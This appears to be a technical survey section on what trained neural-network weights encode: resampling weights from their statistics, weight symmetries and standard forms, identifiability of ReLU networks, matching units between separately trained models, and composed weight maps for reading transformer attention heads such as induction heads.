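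Some pruning methods choose which weights to remove before training begins. Earlier researchers had found that these methods work equally well if someone shuffles the choices within each layer or draws new starting weights. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, compared the distributions of the surviving weights and found that shuffling and redrawing barely changed them. Removing weights at random across the whole network changed the distributions about three to seven times as much. Singh and Liu acknowledge that this doesn't prove the distributions explain the accuracy. But it fits the idea that these methods contribute only the fraction of weights to remove from each layer, so shuffling the choices within a layer loses nothing useful.

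Statistics from a fully trained network can also speed up the training of a new one. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, studied networks that had trained on ImageNet and then learned to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared three ways of starting a network with ImageNet statistics but without the ImageNet arrangement:

- drawing each layer's weights from a normal distribution with the trained layer's mean and variance;
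- drawing them from the trained layer's full histogram;
- shuffling the trained weights themselves.

All three sped up learning by about the same amount compared with an ordinary random start. Matching the exact shape of the histogram therefore gave no further speedup beyond matching the mean and variance, and Raghu and colleagues suggested that any further gain might have to come from correlations between weights. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. With 10,000 retinal photographs, the large network they tested scored 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% with matched means and variances, and 94.8% with the real ImageNet weights. With 100,000 photographs, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. ImageNet training helped so little on this task that matching most of its benefit is a weak test of whether statistics can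 replace learned weights.

The two sets of results are compatible because Raghu and colleagues measured how quickly a full-size network learned, while Frankle and colleagues measured how accurate a heavily pruned one eventually became.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, ran a similar experiment on a transformer with 60 million weights. They trained it on artificial tasks that involve no natural language: LIME, which consists of symbol-substitution puzzles; Set, which removes repeated symbols from a sequence; and Identity, which copies the sequence. They then replaced each weight matrix with random weights drawn to have the same mean and standard deviation, and trained the resulting model on MTOP, a task that converts requests in ordinary language into a logical form. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. Starting from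 ordinary random weights gave 38.6%, and starting from a model trained on a large amount of real text gave 81.0%.

| What the new model starts with | LIME | Set | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the trained weights | 73.7 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Mean and standard deviation of each matrix | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| One scale for the whole model | 34.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |

On MTOP, the matrix statistics recovered 65% to 69% of the benefit of training on real text, but the average over six tasks was 39%. The relative scales of the different matrices seem to matter most, because a single scale for the whole model gave no benefit on MTOP for LIME or Set. Transformers multiply the input to each attention layer by an adjustable factor, which normally starts at 1. Starting it at 0.2 and leaving everything else random was enough to raise the MTOP score to 56.4%.

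The statistics in this experiment can't contain any knowledge of language, because they came from models that were never trained on language. They make the network easier to train, and the network then learns the task from MTOP's 17,000 examples. A good result after further training is therefore no evidence that the statistics contain the function.

### Sampling a new deep network that works

The two-layer formula suggests that a deep network might also keep working if all its hidden units were replaced with new ones from the right distribution. But each layer's weights fit the particular units in the layer before it, so the second layer's weights no longer match after the first layer is resampled.

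Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found a way to restore the match. If two wide layers have different units drawn from the same distribution, they give nearly the same measure of similarity for any pair of inputs, because that measure is an average over many units. Their activations must then be nearly the same up to a rotation (or reflection), which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles. The weights of the next layer need the same rotation. The researchers call networks built this way rainbow networks, and make one from a trained network as follows:

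1. For each layer, compute the covariance of its weights, which records how strongly the units read each direction of their input.
2. Draw new first-layer weights from a normal distribution with that layer's covariance.
3. Run the training images through the old and new first layers, and find the rotation that best matches their activations.
4. Rotate the second layer's covariance in the same way, draw new second-layer weights from it, and continue up the network.
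5. Rotate the original output weights to fit the last resampled layer.

The new weight matrix is W = G Ĉ^(1/2), where the entries of G are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and Ĉ is the rotated covariance. The trained weights affect the new hidden layers only through these covariances and rotations.

The trained network classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At the largest width tested, its resampled version reached 85% with no further training and 89% after the researchers retrained the output layer. The 85% figure better measures how much of the function survived, since the 89% includes some new learning. Methods based on untrained features mostly score below 83% on this task, although one has reached 90%, so part of the resampled network's accuracy may come from its architecture.

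The method works only under narrow conditions. Accuracy fell in smaller networks, and the normal distribution was a poor model of networks trained on ImageNet at the usual widths. The CIFAR-10 networks also had an unusual design in which fixed filters handle the spatial patterns and training adjusts only how to combine their outputs. Guth and colleagues regard the fixed filters as essential, because a single normal distribution can't produce the varied spatial filters that ordinary image networks learn. They proved that rainbow networks converge to a fixed function as their layers get wider, but the guarantee is weak, since even in the best case, making a single layer 16 times as wide only halves the upper bound on its squared error.

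A covariance also contains much more information than a histogram. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 units, it has 8,256 distinct entries, about half the number of weights. But most of this information was unnecessary in one layer of a smaller network of width 128, where keeping only about 30 directions of the covariance did not reduce accuracy.

Guth and colleagues also followed the weights during training. The weights of all the units in a layer stretched together along a few directions, while each unit stayed close to its initial position relative to the others. That position was therefore mostly left over from random initialization, which helps explain why a new random draw could replace it. This is compatible with the digit classifier's failure when Zhang and colleagues gave one layer new random values, because they left the following layers unchanged, whereas the rainbow procedure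 rotates each layer to fit the new units before it.

The same analysis is also relevant to Martin and Mahoney's theory about heavy-tailed spectra. In the sixth layer, more than 25% of the squared singular values could fall outside the range expected for a random matrix. After Guth and colleagues removed the effect of the covariance, 8% fell outside it. They concluded that most of these departures come from correlations between weights rather than from individual weights that follow a power law.

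### Overlaps in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks feed their units' outputs back into the same units. In a low-rank recurrent network, the feedback passes through only a few channels, so a handful of statistics can determine what the network does over time. With one channel and N units, the weight from unit j to unit i is m_i n_j / N. The list n determines how the network combines its units' outputs into a single number κ, and the list m determines how κ affects each unit. These lists are called connectivity vectors. If an input of strength v reaches the units through a third list, I, then κ changes at the rate

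dκ/dt = −κ + E[n φ(κm + vI)],

where φ is the units' nonlinear rule and E is again an average over units. The average has the same form as the two-layer formula, with n as the outgoing weights and m and I as the incoming ones. If n averages zero, shuffling it among the units of a wide network makes this term vanish, and κ decays to zero whatever the input.

When the entries of the three lists come from a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the average equals (κσ_mn + vσ_nI) times the average slope of φ. Here σ_mn is the overlap between m and n, meaning the average of their product over the units, and σ_nI is the overlap between n and I. If the average slope is 1 and σ_mn = 0, κ fades in about one unit of time after the input stops. Raising σ_mn to 0.9 makes κ last about ten times as long, which gives the network a longer memory, even though the separate histograms of m and n can be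 identical in the two cases.

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* relies on an earlier theoretical finding that the number of channels and the overlaps between connectivity vectors fully determine what such networks compute. The overlaps may differ between groups of units. *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* describes how to generate such a network by assigning each unit to a group and drawing its entries in the connectivity vectors from that group's normal distribution.

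Preserving only the overall overlaps is not always enough to preserve what a network computes. For example, a network might have two equal groups of units, with σ_nI equal to 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The overall overlap is zero, so a network resampled from a single normal distribution would not respond to the input. The original network would not respond either while both groups were equally responsive, but it would if another signal silenced the second group. Resampling has to preserve the groups to keep this behavior. In 2022 work, Dubreuil and colleagues used mixtures of normal distributions to resample low-rank recurrent networks, which Guth and colleagues see as a way to extend their own model.

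Successful resampling shows that the preserved statistics are sufficient for one way of doing the task, but not that every network doing the task must have them. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training finds just one of a vast number of solutions.

### Copying one property at a time

An experimenter can also start with random weights and add one property of the trained ones. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for the layers of 13 trained image networks. They used R squared to measure how well a linear formula could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. The table compares layers with one copied property to fully random layers.

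| Property copied from the trained layer | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Better in 11 of 13 networks |
| Singular values | Worse in all 13 |
| How often each unit is active | Worse in all 13 |
| Scales and offsets of the normalization step | Worse in 9 of the 10 networks that have one |

These effects can cancel out, so comparing only trained and random layers can hide them. In ResNet-50, the average R squared of the trained layers was only 0.003 below that of random layers. But copying the singular vectors raised R squared by 0.035, copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021, and matching the units' activity lowered it by 0.022.

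No single property explained the difference between trained and random layers in every network, and combining properties sometimes made the match worse. When Spiridonov and colleagues both copied the singular values and matched the units' activity in the network VGG16, the summed squared differences from the trained layers were about two and a half times as large as for layers with no copied property.

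The experiment shows how each property affects the information that passes through a layer, but it doesn't show whether the network would still classify images correctly. Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, because a classifier may benefit from discarding details that don't affect the answer. The trained layers preserved less of their input than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks.

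### Random networks as a check on interpretability tools

Researchers can also use randomized weights to test methods for explaining networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features, which people or other models then try to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Finding interpretable features is therefore not enough to show that a model learned anything, since the features may only reflect patterns in the text.

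*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes, however, that features from random transformers tend to be simpler than those from trained ones, often responding to one specific token. It also directly compared features from a small trained language model with those from a randomized copy and found only a little similarity.

Trained and random networks differ more clearly in how their features affect one another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how much each of a layer's output features changes when an input feature changes slightly. Far fewer of these effects were large in trained transformers than in copies with new random weights. This gap appeared with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and training the autoencoders to find sparse connections improved the results much more for trained transformers than for random ones.

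## Removing differences between weights that change nothing

Shuffling a trained layer usually ruins the network, but some rearrangements leave its function unchanged. The ten-weight network has two perfect arrangements, which differ only in which hidden unit is labelled A. Larger networks have far more of these harmless differences, and some change the sizes of the weights as well as their positions. Before reading or comparing weights, it therefore helps to put them into a standard form that removes as many of these differences as possible.

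### Relabelling and rescaling hidden units

Suppose part of a network computes W2 σ(W1x + b), where W1 holds the hidden units' incoming weights, b their biases and W2 their outgoing weights, and σ is a nonlinear step that acts on each unit separately. To relabel the units, put the rows of W1 and the entries of b in a new order, and put the columns of W2 in the same order. If P is the matrix that does the reordering and Pᵀ is the one that undoes it, then

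W2Pᵀ σ(PW1x + Pb) = W2PᵀP σ(W1x + b) = W2 σ(W1x + b).

The first step works because σ treats all units alike, so reordering the units before or after applying σ gives the same result. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 of ResNet-50.

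ReLU units also allow rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2, outgoing weight 3 and no bias contributes 3 ReLU(2x) = 6 ReLU(x). With weights of 20 and 0.3, it contributes 0.3 ReLU(20x), which is also 6 ReLU(x). A negative c wouldn't work, because the unit would then be active for the inputs where its output used to be zero.

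Relabelling works with any nonlinear step, but rescaling fails for the sigmoid and tanh functions, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Rescaling also fails for GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that many transformers use.

### Freedom inside an attention head

An attention head decides how much one token should take from another by multiplying their vectors, x and y, by its query matrix Q and key matrix K, and then taking the dot product:

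(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y.

An attention head's behaviour depends on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QᵀK. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with AQ and K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹K leaves that product unchanged. The value matrix V and output matrix O likewise matter only through the product OV, so replacing V with BV and O with OB⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B, doesn't change the head's behaviour either.

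In the smallest version of GPT-2, each head works in 64 dimensions, so A and B have 4,096 entries each. Across all 144 heads, about 1.2 million numbers can be chosen almost freely without changing the output. A single entry of a query matrix therefore means little on its own, but the products are useful for working out how a head behaves. Models that rotate queries and keys according to each token's position allow less freedom, because A must be compatible with the rotations.

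### What goes wrong with raw weights

The most common mistake is to treat a weight's size as a measure of its importance. Suppose one ReLU unit has incoming weight 20 and outgoing weight 0.3, and another has 1 and 1. For positive inputs, the first contributes six times as much as the second. But a pruning rule that removes every weight below 0.5 would disconnect the first unit and keep the second. If the first unit's weights were 2 and 3, its contribution would be the same, but the rule would keep it.

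Rescaling also changes a ReLU layer's weight histogram and singular values. Choosing a different factor for each unit could give a layer a heavy-tailed spectrum without affecting the network's accuracy, so the exponent that Martin and colleagues fit depends on more than the function the network computes.

Labels matter when two networks are averaged. Each input and output weight in one perfect version of the ten-weight network has the same size but the opposite sign in the other. Averaging the two versions sets these weights to zero, leaving a network that can only guess.

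Methods that learn from weights have the same problem. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) trained a model to compress the weights of small networks and reconstruct them. When they added relabelled copies to the training data, the R squared of the reconstructions rose from 0.49 to 0.73 in one version of the method and from 0.88 to 0.96 in another.

### Putting a ReLU network into standard form

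1. Fold in any batch normalization. This step, common in image networks, subtracts a mean m from a unit's total, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a scale g and adds an offset h. All four are constants after training, so multiply the unit's incoming weights by g/s and replace its bias b with g(b − m)/s + h.
2. In the first hidden layer, divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by that length. Incoming weights (3, 4), bias 10 and outgoing weight 2 become (0.6, 0.8), 2 and 10.
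3. Do the same in each later layer in turn. The order matters because changing one layer's outgoing weights changes the next layer's incoming ones.
4. Choose an order for the units, or match them to the units of another network.

Sorting units by the size of their weights is a poor way to choose their order. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, found that the closest sizes in one layer of an image network differed by only about 0.00001. Storing the weights less precisely scrambled the order before it reduced accuracy. Comparing the directions of the weight vectors works much better if the original network is available. This method recovered every unit's position in that layer, even after some further training. The researchers wanted to protect watermarks, signatures that owners hide in a network's weights. Reordering the units can stop the usual methods from finding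 a watermark without changing what the network computes.

### Putting a transformer into standard form

Most transformers normalize a token's vector before each layer reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a vector n. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Write G for the diagonal matrix of scales and h for the offsets. The next matrix W, with bias b, computes

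W(Gn + h) + b = (WG)n + (Wh + b).

The scales and offsets can therefore move into the next matrix and its bias. Without this step, a column of W can look unimportant because its entries are small, even though a large scale makes up for them. For a transformer that normalizes in this way, the procedure is:

1. Replace W with WG and b with Wh + b for every matrix that reads a normalized vector, including the one that produces the final token scores. If the model also uses that last matrix to embed its input tokens, make a separate copy first.
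2. Centre everything that the model writes to the residual stream, by subtracting the mean from each column of the writing matrices and from their biases. Layer normalization would remove these means anyway.
3. Add O times the value bias to the attention layer's output bias. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its value bias always adds the same vector.
4. Replace each head's query and key matrices with their product, and do the same for its value and output matrices. If positions rotate the queries and keys, keep those two matrices separate.
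5. Match or order the MLP units, and fix their scales if they are ReLUs.

Many recent models use RMS normalization, which divides by the vector's root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean. Step 2 can't be used on these models, because the mean affects what later layers receive. With either kind of normalization, the division has to stay because the divisor depends on the input.

Even after folding, the weights aren't unique. RMS normalization then treats all directions alike, so if you rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network's output stays the same. A single entry of a token's vector, such as the fifth, therefore needn't have any meaning of its own.

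### How far a function determines its weights

Two ReLU networks that compute the same function might still differ in ways that relabelling and rescaling can't remove. To find out when this happens, mathematicians study the folds in the function. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces, and a fold can appear wherever a unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 has its fold along the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 10, which determines the weights and bias up to a common factor. A later unit's fold bends where it crosses an earlier unit's fold, and the size of the bend gives information about the weight between the two units.

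In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding turned this into a method for recovering weights from outputs alone. The method looks for folds along random lines through the input space and assigns those that stay straight everywhere to the first layer. It then follows the remaining folds and measures their bends to work out the deeper weights. They proved that, apart from rare exceptions, this recovers all the hidden layers up to relabelling and rescaling if the folds of every two connected units cross and neighbouring pieces of the function have different slopes. In experiments, the method accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

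Some of the missing weights were impossible to recover. If two connected units are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect, so it cannot be inferred from any set of outputs.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. They proved that every such architecture has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to relabelling and rescaling, leaving aside degenerate alternatives. So no other kind of change to the weights preserves the function of every network with that architecture. Particular networks can still allow other changes that preserve their function, which researchers call hidden symmetries.

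A simple example of a hidden symmetry involves one unit that computes h = ReLU(x) and a second that computes ReLU(h − 1). The result is ReLU(x − 1), which has a fold at x = 1 but not at 0, where the first unit folds. Changing the units to h = ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(h − 0.5) gives the same result for every x, although this change neither relabels nor rescales the units.

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how common such freedom is. They generated 5,000 random networks of each shape and counted the independent ways small weight changes could alter each network's function. The table shows the percentage of networks whose count reached the theoretical maximum. Reaching it suggests that a network has no hidden symmetries.

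| Input size and width of hidden layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The method tests a finite set of inputs and can miss some ways a function can change, so the true percentages may be higher. These networks were also untrained, and training could make hidden symmetries more or less common.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings without hidden symmetries. The maximum number of independent ways to change the function is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, since each unit has one free scale. For the digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units, that is 335,114 − 768 = 334,346. Rescaling therefore accounts for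 only about 0.2% of the freedom in choosing the weights, even though it can make them look very different. They also found networks with hidden symmetries in which no unit is redundant, so removing unnecessary units isn't always enough to make the weights unique.

For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a complete test. Apart from degenerate cases, the weights have extra freedom only if at least one of these is true:

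- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on;
- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off;
- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while its other incoming weights and its bias are negative, which can hide a fold as in the example above.

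With three units in each hidden layer, between 62% and 82% of weight settings have no hidden symmetries, which are extra ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes. With ten units, that share rises to at least 99%. Deeper networks are harder to check because, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed, each pair of neighbouring layers can pass a test for hidden symmetries even when the whole network has them.

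These theorems concern functions that agree on every input in some region, but real data may leave many inputs untested. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that first-layer weights can change freely in any direction in which the data is always zero. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten-digit images are always black. If black is coded as zero, the weights from those pixels don't affect the output for any digit, and a large weight there may be left over from initialization.

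### Matching units between separately trained networks

Two training runs with different random starts almost never produce exactly the same function, so we can't tell from the theorems whether their weights should match. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by relabelling one network's units to match another's and then averaging the weights in different proportions. They measured the loss barrier, which is how much higher the worst mixture's loss is than the average loss of the two original networks. If the barrier is zero, no mixture has a higher loss than that average.

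One of their matching methods uses only the weights:

1. Choose a hidden layer, and keep the current order of units in all the others.
2. For every pair of units, one from each network, measure how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and reorder the second network's units accordingly.
4. Repeat for the other layers until nothing changes.

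This takes seconds to minutes but may miss the best overall matching, which is generally too hard to compute exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two other methods. One matches units by their activations on training data, and the other, which is much slower, adjusts the matching to reduce the averaged network's loss.

All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but only when they were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. Relabelling doesn't change a network's function or any layer's histogram, so these improvements came entirely from aligning how the two networks' weights were arranged.

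The result doesn't mean that all good solutions are the same apart from their labels. Matching failed early in training, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no relabelling could connect. Failure to find a good matching is weak evidence that none exists, because there are so many possible matchings. A low barrier shows that the averaged network works, but not that each matched pair of units does the same job. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two units in one network whose outputs were proportional on the inputs examined, although the units' weights were almost unrelated.

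Researchers can also test the role of labels by preventing relabelling from the start. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed some of each unit's weights so that the units were no longer interchangeable. Separately trained networks of this kind had low barriers without any matching, which supports the idea that arbitrary labels cause much of the usual barrier.

Relabelling units isn't enough to align transformers, because their attention heads and residual streams allow other weight changes that leave the output the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used a broader set of changes to find paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models, and did the same for vision transformers. Results improved when each unit could match a blend of several units in the other model instead of just one. But blending units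 can change what a network computes, so a low barrier found this way doesn't show that the original networks differed only in ways that don't affect what they compute.

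## Multiplying weight matrices into end-to-end maps

Putting weights into standard form makes networks easier to compare, but a weight matrix is still hard to interpret without the matrices before and after it. So researchers multiply the matrices along a route through the network. The product, called a composed map, takes the input at the start of the route directly to the output at its end. In a purely linear network, the product of all the layers' matrices describes everything the network computes. Transformers aren't linear, but they contain long linear stretches, and multiplying the matrices in these stretches has helped to show what many attention heads do.

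### Two matrices, lined up in two ways

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and its first layer is W1 = diag(10, 0.1), where diag(p, q) is the matrix that multiplies the first number by p and the second by q.

If both layers of a two-layer linear network are diag(10, 0.1), then W2W1 = diag(100, 0.01), and the network multiplies its first input by 100 and its second by 0.01. If the second layer is diag(0.1, 10) instead, then W2W1 = diag(1, 1), and the network returns its input unchanged. Both versions of W2 have the same entries and the same singular values, so comparing each layer's weight histogram or spectrum can't distinguish the two networks.

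The difference is in how the singular vectors line up. Write each matrix as W = LSRᵀ, where the columns of R are the directions that its channels read, the columns of L are the directions they write, and S holds the singular values. Then

W2W1 = L2 S2 (R2ᵀL1) S1 R1ᵀ.

Each entry of R2ᵀL1 is the cosine of the angle between a direction that the first layer writes and one that the second layer reads. The spectra determine S1 and S2 but not these angles. In the example, rotating the directions that the second layer reads can set the strength of the network's main channel to any value from 1 to 100.

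### How training lines up neighbouring layers

Training tends to produce particular alignments. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent in small steps. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The training data then define a target matrix with its own channels, each with a strength s.

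For each target channel i, let the list a_i hold the weights from its input pattern to the hidden units, and let b_i hold the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. Apart from a constant factor, training reduces

Σ (s_i − a_i·b_i)² + Σ (a_i·b_j)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different channels. The first sum makes a_i and b_i grow and point the same way until their dot product equals s_i. The second pushes the lists of different channels towards right angles, so that one channel's signal doesn't leak into another's output. The network learns strong channels first, and a channel twice as strong takes roughly half as long. If there are too few hidden units for all the channels, the network ends up with only the strongest ones.

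These conditions determine the product W2W1, but many pairs of matrices have the same product. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights. When the training steps are very small, W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ barely changes. If the weights start near zero, this difference stays near zero, so the second layer's input directions must match the first layer's output directions, with matching strengths.

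The amplifying network in the example meets this condition exactly. The network that returns its input doesn't, because the difference there is diag(−99.99, 99.99). Training from near-zero weights could still produce a network that returns its input, but both of its matrices would be rotations or reflections, with all singular values equal to 1.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved a stronger result for deeper linear networks in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*. They considered networks with one output, trained to separate two classes on examples that some linear rule separates perfectly. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, and one channel comes to dominate each matrix. The direction this channel writes approaches the direction the next layer's dominant channel reads, up to a sign. With a standard classification loss, the composed map approaches the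 linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training. Ji and Telgarsky had only preliminary evidence for nonlinear networks. In the last three layers of the image network AlexNet, the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its overall size was much higher than the minimum possible. But random matrices also exceed that minimum, and the measurement didn't test whether neighbouring layers lined up.

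### Reading a transformer from token to token

Elhage and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, leaving out biases and normalization for simplicity. In such a model, an embedding matrix E turns each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix U turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. They built up a description of the whole model's behaviour in four steps.

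**The direct path.** A model with no layers computes UE. Each entry of this matrix gives the effect of the current token on the score of one possible next token, so the model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models still contain this term, which tends to cover pairs that more general rules don't capture.

An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K compares two tokens' vectors through the product QᵀK. Including the embedding matrix E gives the query-key map, EᵀQᵀKE. This map has an entry for every pair of tokens. A large entry means that when the first token is the current one, the head will tend to attend to the second.

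An attention head's value-output map, UOVE, shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. This change depends on which token the head attends to and how strongly. The present token affects it only by influencing how strongly the head attends.

Together, the two maps describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also mistakenly raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key map connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and the value-output map connects it with "mind" and "bay", but neither connects all three tokens. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the expanded weights.

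With about 50,000 tokens, each map has 2.5 billion entries, so people need ways to summarize it. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue of a value-output map corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, positive eigenvalues strongly outweighed negative ones. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

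**The sum of all routes.** Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream. If H1 and H2 stand for the combined action of all the heads in the first and second layers, a two-layer model computes

U(I + H2)(I + H1)E = UE + UH1E + UH2E + UH2H1E,

where I leaves the stream unchanged. The four terms are the direct path, the first-layer heads acting alone, the second-layer heads acting alone, and pairs of heads acting in sequence. With 12 heads in each layer, that makes 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 separate routes. An attention-only model with 12 such layers would have 13 to the power 12, or about 23 trillion.

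To test whether most of the routes could be ignored, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model and saved its attention patterns, which record how much each token attends to every other. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed, first with only the direct path, then with single heads added, then with pairs of heads. Adding the pairs reduced the loss only slightly, and second-layer heads acting alone contributed much more than first-layer ones. Because the attention patterns were fixed, this test measured only the effects of what heads write. A first-layer head can also affect which tokens a second-layer head attends to, and in this model that effect was crucial.

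### Two heads that together continue a repeated phrase

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "red kite" appears and "red" comes up again later, the head attends to "kite", because it came after the earlier "red", and raises the score of "kite" as the next token.

This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token. At the position of "kite", it therefore adds information about "red" to the residual stream.
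2. At the second "red", the induction head's query represents the present token, "red".
3. The induction head's key at "kite" reads what the first head wrote there, which also represents "red". Query and key match, so the head attends to "kite".
4. The induction head's value-output map copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "kite".

The third step appears in the weights as a product of matrices from both heads. Writing 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the induction head, the relevant part of the attention score is given by

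Eᵀ(Q2ᵀK2)(O1V1)E.

For the mechanism to work, this matrix should give high scores when the current token matches the one just before the token being scored, and the induction head's own value-output map should favour copying. Elhage and colleagues found that both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads of their model. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

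A head's attention pattern can be misleading on its own. In this example, the pattern shows that the induction head attends to "kite", but not that it does so because another head had moved information to that position.

### Virtual weights and the composition score

Because the residual stream adds up what the layers write, any component can read directly from any earlier one, even if many layers separate them. The connection between two components is a virtual weight, the product of the later component's input weights and the earlier one's output weights.

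An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, each with its own product:

- through the query, which changes where the later head looks from a given token: (K2ᵀQ2)(O1V1);
- through the key, which changes which tokens attract its attention: (Q2ᵀK2)(O1V1);
- through the value, which changes what it moves: (O2V2)(O1V1).

To measure the strength of such a connection, Elhage and colleagues used the composition score. If W is the matrix that writes and R is the one that reads, the score is

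C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. In the example with diagonal matrices, it is almost exactly 1 for the amplifying network and 0.014 for the one that returns its input.

A score needs a baseline because even unrelated matrices overlap somewhat. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang (2026) derived the baseline exactly in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. If a random rotation separates the two matrices, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

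Wang also showed what the score measures. Let p_k be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its channel k, and let q_l be the same for the writer's channel l. If θ_kl is the angle between the direction that channel k reads and the one that channel l writes, then

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl.

A high score therefore requires the strong channels of both matrices to line up. A connection through one weak channel can be important to the model and still barely affect the score.

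In the first published diagram of these scores, a software bug made Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model look simpler than it was. The corrected scores still showed the connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but they also showed that two induction heads used another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### Finding connections between heads in GPT-2

Researchers already knew of several connections between heads in the smallest GPT-2 from experiments on text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A mover head copies a name from earlier in the text, and inhibition heads make the mover head less likely to copy the repeated name, "John".

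In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) calculated composition scores for this model and found that pairs of heads with known connections didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split each head's value-output matrix into its 64 channels and scored each channel separately. Single channels then stood out, including one in an inhibition head whose score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's channels.

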